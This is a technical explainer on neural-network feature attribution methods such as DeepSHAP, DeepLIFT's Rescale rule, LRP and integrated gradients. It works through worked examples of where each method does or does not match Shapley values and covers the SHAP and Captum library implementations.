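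The difference appears even with one feature. Let $f(x) = x^2$, with $x = 2$ and baselines of −1 and 1. The mean baseline is 0, which gives an attribution of 4 − 0 = 4. Against each baseline separately, the attribution is 4 − 1 = 3, so the average is 3. The correct answer is 3, because the average output over the baselines is 1 and the attribution should account for the rise from 1 to 4. The mean baseline gives the wrong answer because the output at the average baseline is not the average output over the baselines. For a linear function the two are equal, so the mean baseline gives the correct attribution.

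Shrikumar and colleagues had already suggested averaging over several baselines as a heuristic, so the theorem justified an existing practice. However, the theorem still assumes that features are independent, so a hybrid input can combine one patient's sex with another's pregnancy status. It also applies only to exact single-baseline Shapley values, whereas DeepSHAP averages approximate ones, whose errors may or may not cancel across baselines.

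### Dark pixels and older men

Chen and colleagues found that dark pixels got little credit against an all-black baseline in an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. Their convolutional network classified 75.56% of the test images correctly. They explained its output for images of a black plane, a black horse and a black ostrich, first using one all-black image as the baseline and then using 1,000 random training images.

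With the 1,000 baselines, a large share of the credit went to the dark pixels. Integrated gradients and IME, which estimates Shapley values by sampling feature orders, showed the same difference between the black baseline and the varied ones. This is expected because a black pixel doesn't differ from a black baseline, so its exact Shapley value is zero. The low scores are therefore correct for a black baseline, but that baseline is an unhelpful comparison. The demonstration supports using varied baselines but doesn't show that DeepSHAP's values are accurate.

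The explanation depends on which population the baselines come from, so adding more baselines does not always improve it. Chen and colleagues also explained a network that uses health survey data to predict death within fifteen years. For a 74-year-old man, baselines drawn from everyone emphasised mostly age and sex. With baselines drawn from 1,000 men over 60, sex no longer mattered, age mattered less and physical activity mattered much more. Chen and colleagues suggest choosing such groups by clustering people on meaningful features that they cannot change, such as age and sex.

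In a test that replaced older men's most important features with the average for older men, the group-specific attributions did much better than the general ones. The replacement values came from the same group as the baselines, so the test measures whether the attributions explain how an older man's prediction differs from those of other older men, but not whether that is the right comparison to make.

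### Chaining whole models

The components in the chain rule need not be layers of a neural network. The 2021 paper extends the rule to a series of models, such as a network that feeds into a set of decision trees, and calls this extension the generalized rescale rule.

Let the models be $h_1, \dots, h_k$, each taking the outputs of the one before. Start by attributing the final output to the inputs of $h_k$. Then go back one model at a time. If output $b$ of model $h_i$ holds credit $\psi^{i+1}_b$, and that output differs from its baseline by $\Delta_b$, input $a$ of the model gets

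$$\psi^i_a = \sum_b \frac{\hat\phi_{a \to b}}{\Delta_b}\,\psi^{i+1}_b,$$

where $\hat\phi_{a \to b}$ is the attribution of input $a$ for output $b$ within that one model. Where $\Delta_b$ is zero, the rule sets the ratio $\psi^{i+1}_b/\Delta_b$ to zero.

Suppose an explanation of a bank model's decision attributes 6 units to a customer's credit score. The score is 30 points above its baseline, and the credit agency's explanation attributes 20 of those points to payment history and 10 to account age. Payment history then gets 20/30 of the 6 units, which is 4, and account age gets 2.

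Efficiency holds at every stage as long as each model's own attributions satisfy it. The proof is the same as for DeepLIFT's multipliers. The attributions $\hat\phi_{a \to b}$ sum to $\Delta_b$ over the inputs $a$, which cancels the denominator and leaves $\psi^{i+1}_b$. Each stage therefore has the same total credit as the next, and at the last model this total equals the difference in the final output. An output with $\Delta_b = 0$ doesn't break this if it has no credit, which is the case for Shapley values and for the Rescale rule. The credit at each stage can also serve as an explanation by itself, for example of how much the bank relied on the score.

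Chen and colleagues use the Rescale rule for neural networks, exact formulas for linear models, and the exact algorithm TreeSHAP for decision trees. If every model in the series is linear, the result equals the Shapley values. Otherwise it approximates them, for the same reason as in a single network.

They tested the rule on several series of models:

- **Digits.** A convolutional network extracted features from handwritten digits, and a tree model used them to recognise zeros. When the researchers erased the 10% of pixels with the highest or lowest attributions, DeepSHAP did about as well as IME and better than Kernel SHAP and LIME. It ran about ten times as fast as the alternatives, which had 100,000 samples each.
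- **Credit.** A simulated fraud model and a simulated credit model fed a bank's model. DeepSHAP was competitive with the best of the other methods, and the institutions would not have to share their models. They would only need to agree on the baselines and pass attributions to each other.
- **Errors.** A model's loss, the measure of how wrong a prediction is, can serve as the last function in the series. The researchers switched body weight from kilograms to pounds in part of the test data for a mortality model. For people who had died, attributions of the loss exposed the problem. For the others it was hard to see.

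These tests check whether removing highly ranked features changes the output as expected. None of them measures the distance from exact Shapley values.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSHAP is not guaranteed to satisfy properties such as implementation invariance, which requires two models with identical outputs for every input to get identical attributions. They recommend it for debugging and for finding leads to study further. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest running a method with such guarantees to completion or using a model that people can interpret directly. They make an exception for chains of proprietary models, where neither option may be feasible. In their own credit example, the approximation may therefore be the only explanation available, even though the decision matters a great deal to the applicant.

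### What the libraries compute

Most people encounter DeepSHAP through DeepExplainer in the SHAP library or DeepLiftShap in Captum. Both compute DeepLIFT attributions against each baseline and average the results.

The SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 background examples. Computation grows in proportion to their number, while the error in the estimated average output shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of that number. By default, DeepExplainer checks that the attributions add up to the output minus the average output over the background examples.

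Captum requires at least two baselines and directs users with only one to its ordinary DeepLIFT function. Only on request does it report the gap between the sum of the attributions and the output difference, with a separate figure for each pair of example and baseline. Separate figures are more informative than a check on the average, in which gaps of 0.5 and −0.5 for two baselines would cancel.

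The maintainers' description of SHAP 0.54.1, released in October 2026, mentions Shapley equations for components such as the maximum. How widely these apply depends on how a model computes its maximum. For a function that compares two inputs, an older copy of SHAP's *deep_tf.py*, which handles TensorFlow models, averages over both orders of adding the inputs. For max pooling, it assigns all the credit to the largest input, as does Captum's June 2026 code. With scores of 5, 4 and 0 and a zero baseline, Captum's pooling rule therefore gives (5, 0, 0), the answer that Lundberg and Lee set out to correct. A model that instead compares two tensors at a time gets (3, 2, 0) under SHAP's two-input rule. Both answers pass the additivity check because they sum to 5.

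Operations without a rule of their own are a more serious problem. Captum uses their ordinary gradients and raises no error, so a user who doesn't ask it to report the gap may never notice the problem. Captum does raise an error if a network uses the same activation module twice, because it stores only one set of values per module.

The older TensorFlow code in SHAP could fail in two ways, depending on TensorFlow's mode. In one mode, an unlisted operation kept its ordinary gradient, and the additivity check then stopped the calculation if the totals differed by 0.01 or more. This threshold is in the units of the model's output, so it is strict for a model that predicts house prices in dollars and lenient for one that predicts very small probabilities. In the other mode, the program looked for a special gradient under the operation's name and stopped if there was none. Users reported both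 failures on SHAP's Issues page in April 2024.

DeepExplainer has gained support for new layer types one at a time. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) show that it added the SELU activation function for TensorFlow in March 2024 and for PyTorch that May. Support for PyTorch's Identity layer, which returns its input unchanged, followed in June 2025. The maintainers still describe PyTorch support as preliminary, so there is good reason to leave the additivity check on for PyTorch models.

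## What has to be linear for these methods to equal the Shapley value

Lundberg and Lee justify DeepLIFT as an approximation to the Shapley value by assuming that the input features are independent and the deep model is linear. The model only needs to be linear across the hybrid inputs, which take some features from the actual input and the rest from the baseline. If no unit of a ReLU network switches on or off among these inputs, the Rescale rule gives the exact Shapley values, and so do gradient-times-input and epsilon-LRP when the baseline is zero. If a unit does switch, all three methods can be wrong, even when they agree with one another.

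### The assumptions behind the approximation

The argument that one backward pass approximates the Shapley values has three premises:

1. An absent feature takes its baseline value, whatever values the other features have.
2. The credit within each component of the network is exact.
3. Multiplying credit along each path and adding up the paths gives the right credit for the whole network.

With a single stated baseline, the first premise holds by definition, because hybrid inputs are built that way.

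DeepSHAP treats a component's inputs as if each could switch from its baseline value to its actual value independently. This assumption does not hold inside the network, because hidden units share inputs. In the earlier example, $x_1 = y_1 + y_2$ and $x_2 = 2y_2$ were the inputs to a maximum. Switching on $y_1$ alone changes $x_1$ to 3, but the calculation for the maximum considers only 0 and 5 as values of $x_1$. Switching on $y_2$ changes both $x_1$ and $x_2$.

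The second premise holds for affine maps and for activation functions considered alone, but it fails for a whole unit under Rescale, as the split at $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ showed.

Lundberg and Lee label the last step of the chaining a linear approximation. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) state in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* that the chain rule does not hold in general for Shapley values. It does hold when everything after a unit is affine, because the Shapley values of a weighted sum of functions are the same weighted sum of each function's Shapley values. That is why the error in the earlier two-layer network, which had a linear output, came entirely from inside $h_1$.

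### Linear near the input, or linear across the hybrids

A function is locally linear at an input if it is linear in some neighbourhood of that input. A ReLU network is locally linear at almost every input, because a small enough change leaves every unit on the same side of its threshold. The gradient gives the exact effect of such changes, but the Shapley value depends on large changes, in which whole features are set to their baseline values.

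Near $(2, 1)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ equals $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, so the gradient is exact there. Gradient-times-input extends this formula to the baseline $(0, 0)$, where it gives −1 but the unit outputs 0.

While the pattern of active and inactive units stays fixed, a ReLU network is affine. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) argues that DeepLIFT's multipliers are then fixed too, which is true if the baseline has the same pattern as the example. Otherwise the multipliers can vary even though the network is locally linear. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$ with a zero baseline, the multiplier is 1/11 at $x = 11$ and 1/2 at $x = 20$, although the unit is active at both points.

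Now suppose that each ReLU is either active on every hybrid input or inactive on every one, counting the baseline and the example as hybrids. The network then follows a single affine formula on all of them:

$$f(x) = c + \sum_i a_i x_i.$$

Switching feature $i$ from its baseline value to its input value adds $a_i(x_i - x'_i)$ to the output, whatever order the features are switched in, so that is its Shapley value. Each ReLU's Rescale multiplier equals its slope, 1 or 0, so Rescale gives the same value. Gradient-times-input and epsilon-LRP also give this value if the baseline is zero, even in a network with biases.

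The two-layer network met this condition when its baseline moved to $(1, 0)$, because across the hybrid inputs the pre-activation of $h_1$ was never negative and that of $h_2$ was never positive. Rescale then gave 3 and 3, the exact Shapley values.

The condition is easy to check for a unit in the first layer. Its pre-activation is lowest when only the negative contributions are included, at $z^0 + \Delta z^-$, and highest when only the positive ones are, at $z^0 + \Delta z^+$. These are the two extra points that RevealCancel uses. If neither value is negative, or neither is positive, the unit never switches between active and inactive.

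Large networks are unlikely to pass this test at every unit. In the ImageNet classifiers with biases that Hesse and colleagues measured, gradient-times-input differed greatly from integrated gradients. The two would have matched if those classifiers had passed the test.

### Rescale is exact for quadratic activations

A network can fail this condition and still get exact attributions. Consider one unit with any quadratic activation function, $g(t) = \alpha t^2 + \beta t + \gamma$. Let $d_i = w_i\,\Delta x_i$ be input $i$'s contribution to the pre-activation, and let $D$ be the sum of all the contributions. If the inputs already switched on contribute $s$, switching on $i$ changes the output by

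$$g(z^0 + s + d_i) - g(z^0 + s) = d_i\bigl[\alpha(2z^0 + 2s + d_i) + \beta\bigr].$$

The Shapley value averages this over all orders. Each of the other inputs comes before $i$ in half of them, so the average of $s$ is $(D - d_i)/2$. Since $s$ appears only to the first power, we can substitute its average:

$$\phi_i = d_i\bigl[\alpha(2z^0 + D) + \beta\bigr].$$

The bracket no longer depends on $i$. It is the slope of the secant from $z^0$ to $z^0 + D$, which is the Rescale multiplier:

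$$\frac{g(z^0 + D) - g(z^0)}{D} = \alpha(2z^0 + D) + \beta.$$

Rescale is therefore exact for any number of inputs, any bias and any baseline, even though the unit is not linear. It is also exact for a network with one hidden layer of such units and a linear output.

The result fails for a cubic. Let $g(h) = h^3$, with a baseline pre-activation of 0 and contributions of 2 and 1, so that the output rises from 0 to 27:

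| Order | Input contributing 2 | Input contributing 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger first | 8 − 0 = 8 | 27 − 8 = 19 |
| Smaller first | 27 − 1 = 26 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Shapley value | 17 | 10 |
| Rescale | 18 | 9 |

The Rescale multiplier is 27/3 = 9, which gives 18 and 9. For any two contributions $p$ and $q$, the error in the attribution of $p$ is

$$p(p+q)^2 - \tfrac12\bigl[p^3 + (p+q)^3 - q^3\bigr] = \tfrac12\,pq(p - q).$$

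For a cubic function of two summed contributions, Rescale's error relative to the Shapley value is zero when the contributions are equal. When both are positive, Rescale gives too much credit to the larger one. A bias does not change the error, because expanding $(z^0 + h)^3$ adds only terms of degree two or less in $h$, for which Rescale equals the Shapley value.

A smooth activation function is close to a quadratic over short distances, so Rescale is accurate there. For tanh with a baseline pre-activation of 0 and contributions of 0.2 and 0.1, Rescale attributes 0.1942 to the larger input, whose Shapley value is 0.1945. Gradient-times-input attributes 0.1830 to it. When the contributions are 2 and 1, Rescale attributes 0.663 to the larger input, but its Shapley value is 0.599.

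A ReLU bends sharply at one point, so no quadratic matches it on both sides of that point. Rescale can still equal the Shapley value for a ReLU at particular values, as it did for $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b + c - 1)$ at $(2, 2, -1)$.

### Why stacking layers brings the error back

Two quadratic units in a row are enough to break the equality with the Shapley value. Let $h = (x_1 + x_2)^2$ and $y = h^2$, with a zero baseline and the example $(2, 1)$. Between the baseline and the example, $h$ rises from 0 to 9 and $y$ from 0 to 81.

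Rescale is exact for each unit alone. It divides the 9 in $h$ into 6 and 3, which are the Shapley values for $h$, and attributes all 81 of $y$ to $h$. Chaining these steps multiplies 6 and 3 by the outer multiplier, 81/9 = 9, to get 54 and 27, but the Shapley values for $y$ are 48 and 33.

The following table shows where the multiplier of 9 goes wrong:

| Step | Change in $h$ | Slope of $h^2$ over that change | Change in $y$ |
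|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ goes first | 0 to 4 | 4 | 16 |
| $x_1$ goes second | 1 to 9 | 10 | 80 |
| $x_2$ goes first | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ goes second | 4 to 9 | 13 | 65 |

On average $x_1$ changes $h$ by 6, as Rescale found, but the slope of $h^2$ is never 9 during any of these changes. Most of the effect of $x_2$ on $h$ comes when $h$ is already large and $h^2$ is steep. Averaging within the first unit discards this information, which is needed at the second unit. If the second unit were linear, its slope would be the same in every row and the loss would not matter.

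### Equal functions with different attributions

Rescale works unit by unit, so its attributions can differ between two networks that compute the same function in different ways. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this lack of implementation invariance a basic defect, because credit for an output should depend only on the inputs and the function. Training can produce either of two such networks, depending on its random starting point.

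Their counterexample uses two small ReLU networks:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

If $x_1$ is at least 1, both expressions inside the outer ReLU are the same. If $x_1$ is smaller, neither is positive and both networks output 0. At $(3, 1)$ with a zero baseline, the output of 1 divides as follows:

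| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale, network on the left | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Rescale, network on the right | 2 | −1 |
| RevealCancel, both networks | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Epsilon-LRP, both networks | 3 | −1 |
| Exact Shapley value | 1.5 | −0.5 |

In the left network, the threshold is at the outer ReLU, so Rescale reduces the credit of both inputs. In the right network, the threshold is at a ReLU that only $x_1$ feeds, so only $x_1$ loses credit.

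Sundararajan and colleagues say the failure occurs because the chain rule does not hold for finite differences. Their inequality is an equality when every quantity is a single number, because the middle differences cancel. The problem arises when several features meet at a unit, as they do here.

They report that LRP also gives the two networks different attributions, but this depends on the version of LRP. In a ReLU network, epsilon-LRP with the bias in its denominator equals gradient-times-input. The gradient depends only on the function the network computes, so both networks get the same attributions. If the denominator leaves out the bias, LRP gives the two networks the same differing attributions as Rescale.

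The counterexample also shows that Rescale can be inexact even when a network's function is affine. Adding $x_1 + x_2$ to the left network's output and subtracting the right network's output gives a network that computes $x_1 + x_2$ for every input. The Shapley values at $(3, 1)$ are therefore 3 and 1, but Rescale gives 2.5 and 1.5. The guarantee requires every unit to behave linearly across the hybrid inputs, and some units here switch.

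The effect can be much larger with other LRP rules. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a test on VGG19, an image classifier, in which each classification head receives only one cell of a grid of images. Adding a suitable linear layer before the head leaves the function unchanged. But the z-plus rule then moves nearly all the attribution to cells that have no connection to the output and therefore have Shapley values of zero.

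### How each method divides an interaction

In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) explain the disagreements by expanding the function as a Taylor series around the baseline. A term that contains only one feature is an independent effect, and a term that contains several is an interaction effect. Attribution methods differ in how they divide these terms among the features.

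One example is a scene classifier, $3\,\text{book} + 2\,\text{desk}\cdot\text{lamp}\cdot\text{book}$, where each variable is 1 if the object is present. With all three objects present, the output is 5. The Shapley value gives the book all 3 units of its independent effect and a third of the interaction, 3.67 in total. Occlusion-1, which removes one feature at a time, gives the book the whole interaction and a score of 5. It also gives the desk and the lamp 2 each, so the scores add up to 9.

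For one unit, Deng and colleagues prove that Rescale divides each term in proportion to the features' exponents, whereas the Shapley value divides it equally among the features involved. The cubic example shows the difference. With $p = 2$ and $q = 1$,

$$(p + q)^3 = p^3 + 3p^2q + 3pq^2 + q^3 = 8 + 12 + 6 + 1.$$

The Shapley value splits the interaction terms, 12 and 6, equally between the two inputs, so the larger input gets 8 + 6 + 3 = 17. Rescale splits each term in proportion to the exponents, giving the larger input two thirds of the 12 and one third of the 6, for a total of 8 + 8 + 2 = 18. In a quadratic, the only interaction is $pq$, whose exponents are equal, so both methods split it equally.

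The other methods divide the terms differently:

- Integrated gradients uses the exponents, like Rescale. For any single unit, the two methods give identical attributions.
- RevealCancel gives half of an interaction between positive and negative inputs to each group, then uses the exponents within the group.
- DeepSHAP divides interactions equally, but only if it treats the whole unit as one component, which the libraries do not.
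- The alpha-beta rule can give positive inputs part of an interaction that involves only negative inputs, and the reverse.

According to Deng and colleagues, gradient-times-input and epsilon-LRP use only first-order independent effects. This conflicts with their definitions, which take derivatives at the baseline, while gradient-times-input takes them at the example. In the scene example, gradient-times-input gives 5, 2 and 2, the same as Occlusion-1. With a zero baseline, it multiplies each term by the feature's exponent, so it counts a term of total degree 3 three times.

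Deng and colleagues propose that a faithful method should cover nearly all the terms, assign each term only to the features in it, and distribute each term exactly once. Rescale, RevealCancel, DeepSHAP, integrated gradients and the Shapley value satisfy all three principles. Methods that satisfy them can still disagree, because the principles do not determine how to divide a term among its features. Deng and colleagues note that satisfying the principles does not make a method ideal.

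Their results for the backward methods also cover only one layer at a time, and they left those methods out of the numerical check. They checked seven other methods, using terms of at most second order. For such terms, dividing in proportion to the exponents gives the same answer as dividing equally, so the check could not have distinguished integrated gradients from the Shapley value.

A ReLU has no Taylor series at its bend, but we can still compute interaction effects from its outputs on hybrid inputs. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at $(3, 1)$, $x_1$ alone adds 3, $x_2$ alone adds 0, and both together add 2, so the interaction is −1. The Shapley value splits this equally between the inputs. The four methods that agreed on this unit earlier all assign the whole −1 to $x_2$, so their agreement does not count as four independent confirmations.

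### Sensitivity-n: testing groups of features

A single number per feature cannot describe interactions. Ancona and colleagues based a test called Sensitivity-n on this limitation. An attribution method satisfies it for a given $n$ if the attributions of any $n$ features add up to the drop in the output when those features are set to zero. When $n$ is the total number of features, this condition is the efficiency axiom. Occlusion-1 satisfies the test for $n = 1$ by construction.

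The idea came from comparing Occlusion-1 with integrated gradients on an image of a handwritten zero, removing pixels in the order each method ranked them. Occlusion-1's ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels integrated gradients' ranking had the larger effect. Removing one pixel can have little effect when its neighbours carry the same information, even if removing the whole group can have a large one.

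Their Proposition 4 states that, with a zero baseline, Occlusion-1, integrated gradients, gradient-times-input, epsilon-LRP and Rescale all satisfy Sensitivity-n for every $n$ if and only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task, and that the methods are then equivalent. In a linear model, each method gives feature $i$ its coefficient times its value, and the products for any group of features sum to the effect of removing that group. According to the proof, removing some pair of features together from a nonlinear model has a different effect from the sum of removing each one alone, so no single number per feature can satisfy the test for both $n = 1$ and $n = 2$.

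The proposition needs two refinements. First, $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ is nonlinear but has no interaction, so no such pair exists. Gradient-times-input still fails on it because it gives each input twice its Shapley value. Second, the proof replaces every activation function with the identity, so "behaves linearly" must refer to the units. Rescale fails on the network above even though the network computes the linear function $x_1 + x_2$.

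Attributions that pass for every $n$ are the Shapley values, because each feature then changes the output by the same amount regardless of the order in which features are removed. But Shapley values don't always pass. For $\min(5, 3)$ they are 1.5 each, while removing either input lowers the output by 3. A poor score can therefore come from interactions in the network rather than from an error in approximating the Shapley values.

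Since no method can pass in general, Ancona and colleagues measured how nearly each one did. For each input and each group size, they drew 100 random groups of features. They then computed the Pearson correlation between the groups' summed attributions and the resulting drops in the output. Group sizes ran from one feature to about 80% of them, and the researchers averaged the correlations over about 1,000 inputs per dataset. They tested these networks:

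| Data | Network | Activation functions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | two hidden layers of 512 units | ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, softplus | 97.9–98.1% |
| MNIST digits | two convolutional layers, one hidden dense layer | ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, softplus | 98.6–99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | four convolutional layers, one hidden dense layer | ReLU | 80.5% |
| ImageNet photographs | Inception V3, already trained | its own | 95.9% |
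| IMDB film reviews | one hidden layer of 250 units | ReLU | 87.3% |
| IMDB film reviews | LSTM with 64 units | ReLU and the LSTM's gates | 87.3% |

Softplus, $\ln(1 + e^z)$, is a smooth version of the ReLU. An LSTM is a network that processes a sequence word by word and uses gates to control what it stores.

On the film reviews, the network with one hidden layer came close to the linear case. All five methods gave equivalent results, with the maximum correlation at almost every group size. Each word contributed to the output almost independently of its context. The other networks showed larger differences:

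- Occlusion-1 did best for the smallest groups, and its correlation fell steadily as the groups grew. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP were better suited to larger groups.
- Rescale and integrated gradients tracked each other closely, except on the LSTM. Its gates multiply signals together, and the DeepLIFT version in the test had no rule for products.
- Epsilon-LRP matched gradient-times-input on the ReLU networks but failed with sigmoid and softplus. Neither function is zero at zero, so very large values of $f(z)/z$ can concentrate the credit on a few features.
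- On the tanh network without convolutions, gradient-times-input came closer to Occlusion-1 than the other backward methods did.
- On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

These tests use real networks but measure only part of what an attribution should get right. Pearson correlation does not change if a method doubles all its attributions, so it does not detect errors of scale. The zero baseline was mid-grey on the digits, because the researchers had coded the background as −1 and the strokes as 1. The close match between Rescale and integrated gradients does not show that either is close to the Shapley value.

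### Measuring the error, and living with it

Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) compared the methods with Shapley values directly. For a network that predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features, they computed exact values for 100 patients' records, using 262,144 network evaluations per record. For the simulated DNA task from the DeepLIFT paper and for handwritten digits, they sampled feature orders until the estimates converged. The digits took 6 million evaluations, about four hours for 50 images.

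On all three tasks, their own method, which tracks the average effect of random groups of features through the network, came closer to the Shapley values than DeepLIFT, integrated gradients or Occlusion-1 did. It needs many evaluations per input, while DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass. On the DNA task, the best backward method was the mixture of Rescale and RevealCancel that Shrikumar and colleagues had recommended for finding motifs. The researchers called the backward methods "fast but coarse" approximations.

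Chen and colleagues defend DeepSHAP by arguing that a fast, coarse approximation may be enough for debugging. When they explained the loss of a tree-based mortality model, DeepSHAP ran about a hundred times as fast as the sampling methods. Removing the features it ranked highly changed the loss about as much as, or more than, removing those the slower methods ranked highly. They also consider it an advantage that DeepSHAP satisfies the efficiency property at every stage.

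The speed argument is stronger than the efficiency argument. The two equivalent networks above received different attributions that both added up to 1, so checking the total would not have revealed the error. But a developer who uses an attribution only as a lead can check it by resetting the suspect feature to its baseline and rerunning the network. A lender who gives an applicant the attribution as the reason for refusing a loan makes no such check afterwards.

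In 2026, Boetius and colleagues published an algorithm that computes provable bounds on the exact Shapley value. When the exact size of an attribution matters, it can be checked against these bounds. The algorithm finishes immediately on a linear model and can stop early when groups of hybrid inputs fall within linear regions of a network, so the check tends to take the least computation where the backward methods are most accurate.

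## Saturating units: sigmoids, thresholds and redundant inputs

A unit is saturated when small changes in its pre-activation have little or no effect on its output. Gradient-times-input then gives the unit's inputs almost no credit, even if they caused the saturation. DeepLIFT does give them credit, because it calculates its multipliers from the whole change from the baseline. But when several inputs could each saturate the unit alone, the Rescale rule can divide that credit very differently from the Shapley value.

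### Hard and soft saturation

*Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024) distinguishes functions that saturate hard, with a slope of exactly zero beyond some point, from those that saturate softly, with a slope that only approaches zero. The ReLU saturates hard for negative pre-activations. The sigmoid and tanh saturate softly on both sides. At $z = 4$ the sigmoid outputs 0.98 with a slope of 0.02, and at $z = 10$ its slope is below 0.0001.

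A unit can be important even when its gradient is close to zero. In their 2016 preprint, Shrikumar and colleagues gave the example of gates in recurrent networks, which are sigmoid units that let a signal through or block it. A gate has its most decisive effect when it is fully open or fully shut, and its gradient nearly vanishes in both states.

Saturation also occurs in language models. *EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that score the connections between a model's components by multiplying a change in activation by a gradient. For one connection in a GPT-2 model, the gradient was close to zero on the first and last fifths of the straight line between the activations for two prompts, so a single gradient taken at either end would have missed the connection's effect. Averaging the gradient over five points helped only partly, because some of the points fell on these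 flat stretches. The exact average includes the flat stretches correctly, but they make a five-point estimate of it unreliable. The paper's method instead chooses a path that depends on the model, which improved the match between the selected connections and the full model's behaviour by up to 17.7% on individual datasets.

### Two inputs that are each enough

Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate saturation with a network that has one hidden ReLU:

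$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b).$$

The output $y$ equals $a + b$ until that sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1. At the zero baseline, the ReLU outputs 1 and $y$ is 0. At $(1, 1)$, the ReLU's pre-activation is −1, so it outputs 0 and $y$ is 1.

The ReLU is inactive at $(1, 1)$, so both partial derivatives are zero and gradient-times-input assigns zero to both inputs. Epsilon-LRP also assigns them zero and attributes the whole output to the bias of 1 in the output layer. Occlusion-1, which resets one feature at a time, assigns zero to both as well, because either input alone keeps the output at 1.

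Under the Rescale rule, the pre-activation falls by 2 and the ReLU's output by 1, so the multiplier is 1/2. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, and their signs cancel. Each input therefore gets 1 × 1/2 = 0.5. These are also the Shapley values: whichever input comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. (The 2017 paper says at one point that the slope from the ReLU to $y$ is zero. That slope is −1. The zero slope is inside the ReLU.)

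The agreement at $(1, 1)$ depends on the inputs being equal:

| $(a, b)$ | Output | Gradient-times-input | Rescale, RevealCancel | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.25) | 0.75 | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25 |
| (1, 0.5) | 1 | 0, 0 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| (3, 1) | 1 | 0, 0 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| (9, 1) | 1 | 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

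In the first row the ReLU stays active throughout, so the network is linear over the hybrid inputs and all the methods agree. In the last two rows, either input alone saturates the unit, so the Shapley values stay equal however large $a$ becomes. Rescale instead divides the credit in proportion to the sizes of the inputs. At $(3, 1)$ the pre-activation falls by 4 and the ReLU's output falls by 1. Rescale spreads the fall in output evenly over the whole fall in pre-activation, although the output reaches zero after the pre-activation has fallen by 1 and the remaining fall of 3 has no effect.

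The finite difference recovers the correct total credit but doesn't divide it among the inputs as Shapley values do. If ten inputs have the values 1 to 10 and any one of them is enough to saturate the unit, each has a Shapley value of 0.1, while Rescale's attributions range from 0.02 to 0.18.

RevealCancel does not help because both inputs lower the pre-activation, so they belong to the same group. Even the RevealCancel-Mean variant, which is exact for two unequal inputs, would leave five of the ten in each group.

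Redundancy also makes it misleading to check an attribution by resetting one input at a time. At $(3, 1)$, where $a$ is attributed 0.75, resetting either $a$ or $b$ to zero leaves the output at 1, which suggests that neither has any effect. Only resetting both shows that the output depends on them.

### Dividing by a pre-activation near zero

Epsilon-LRP has a different problem with activation functions for which $f(0) \neq 0$. It passes credit back through a unit at the rate $f(z)/z$, which for these functions grows without limit as $z$ approaches zero. A sigmoid at $z = 0.01$ outputs 0.5025, so the rate is about 50, although the slope there is about 0.25.

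A sigmoid unit outputs 0.5 when its pre-activation is zero, and a pre-activation of 0.01 raises the output by only 0.0025, to 0.5025. LRP has no baseline to subtract, so it attributes the whole 0.5025 to that pre-activation. With a baseline pre-activation of zero, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule subtracts the 0.5 first and attributes only the remaining 0.0025.

For example, take a sigmoid unit with pre-activation $x_1 - x_2$, a zero baseline and the example $(3, 2.99)$:

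| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-LRP, negligible $\epsilon$ | 150.75 | −150.25 | 0.5025 |
| Rescale | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.0025 |
| RevealCancel, exact Shapley value | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.0025 |

If $x_2$ rises to 3.01, the pre-activation becomes −0.01, and LRP's attributions change to about −149 and 150. Both signs have flipped, although the output has barely changed. A larger stabilizer would shrink the attributions, but their size would then depend mostly on the stabilizer.

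Saturation causes a milder error in Rescale here. Rescale multiplies the full contributions of 3 and −2.99 by 0.25, the sigmoid's slope near zero. Each input alone would drive the unit into a flatter part of the curve, which reduces the magnitude of its Shapley value.

The ratio behaves well for activation functions that pass through the origin:

| Activation | $f(0)$ | $f(z)/z$ at $z = 0.01$ | Slope at $z = 0.01$ | $f(z)/z$ at $z = 4$ | Slope at $z = 4$ |
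|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 50.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Softplus | 0.69 | 69.8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Tanh | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| ReLU | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GELU | 0 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SiLU | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.05 |

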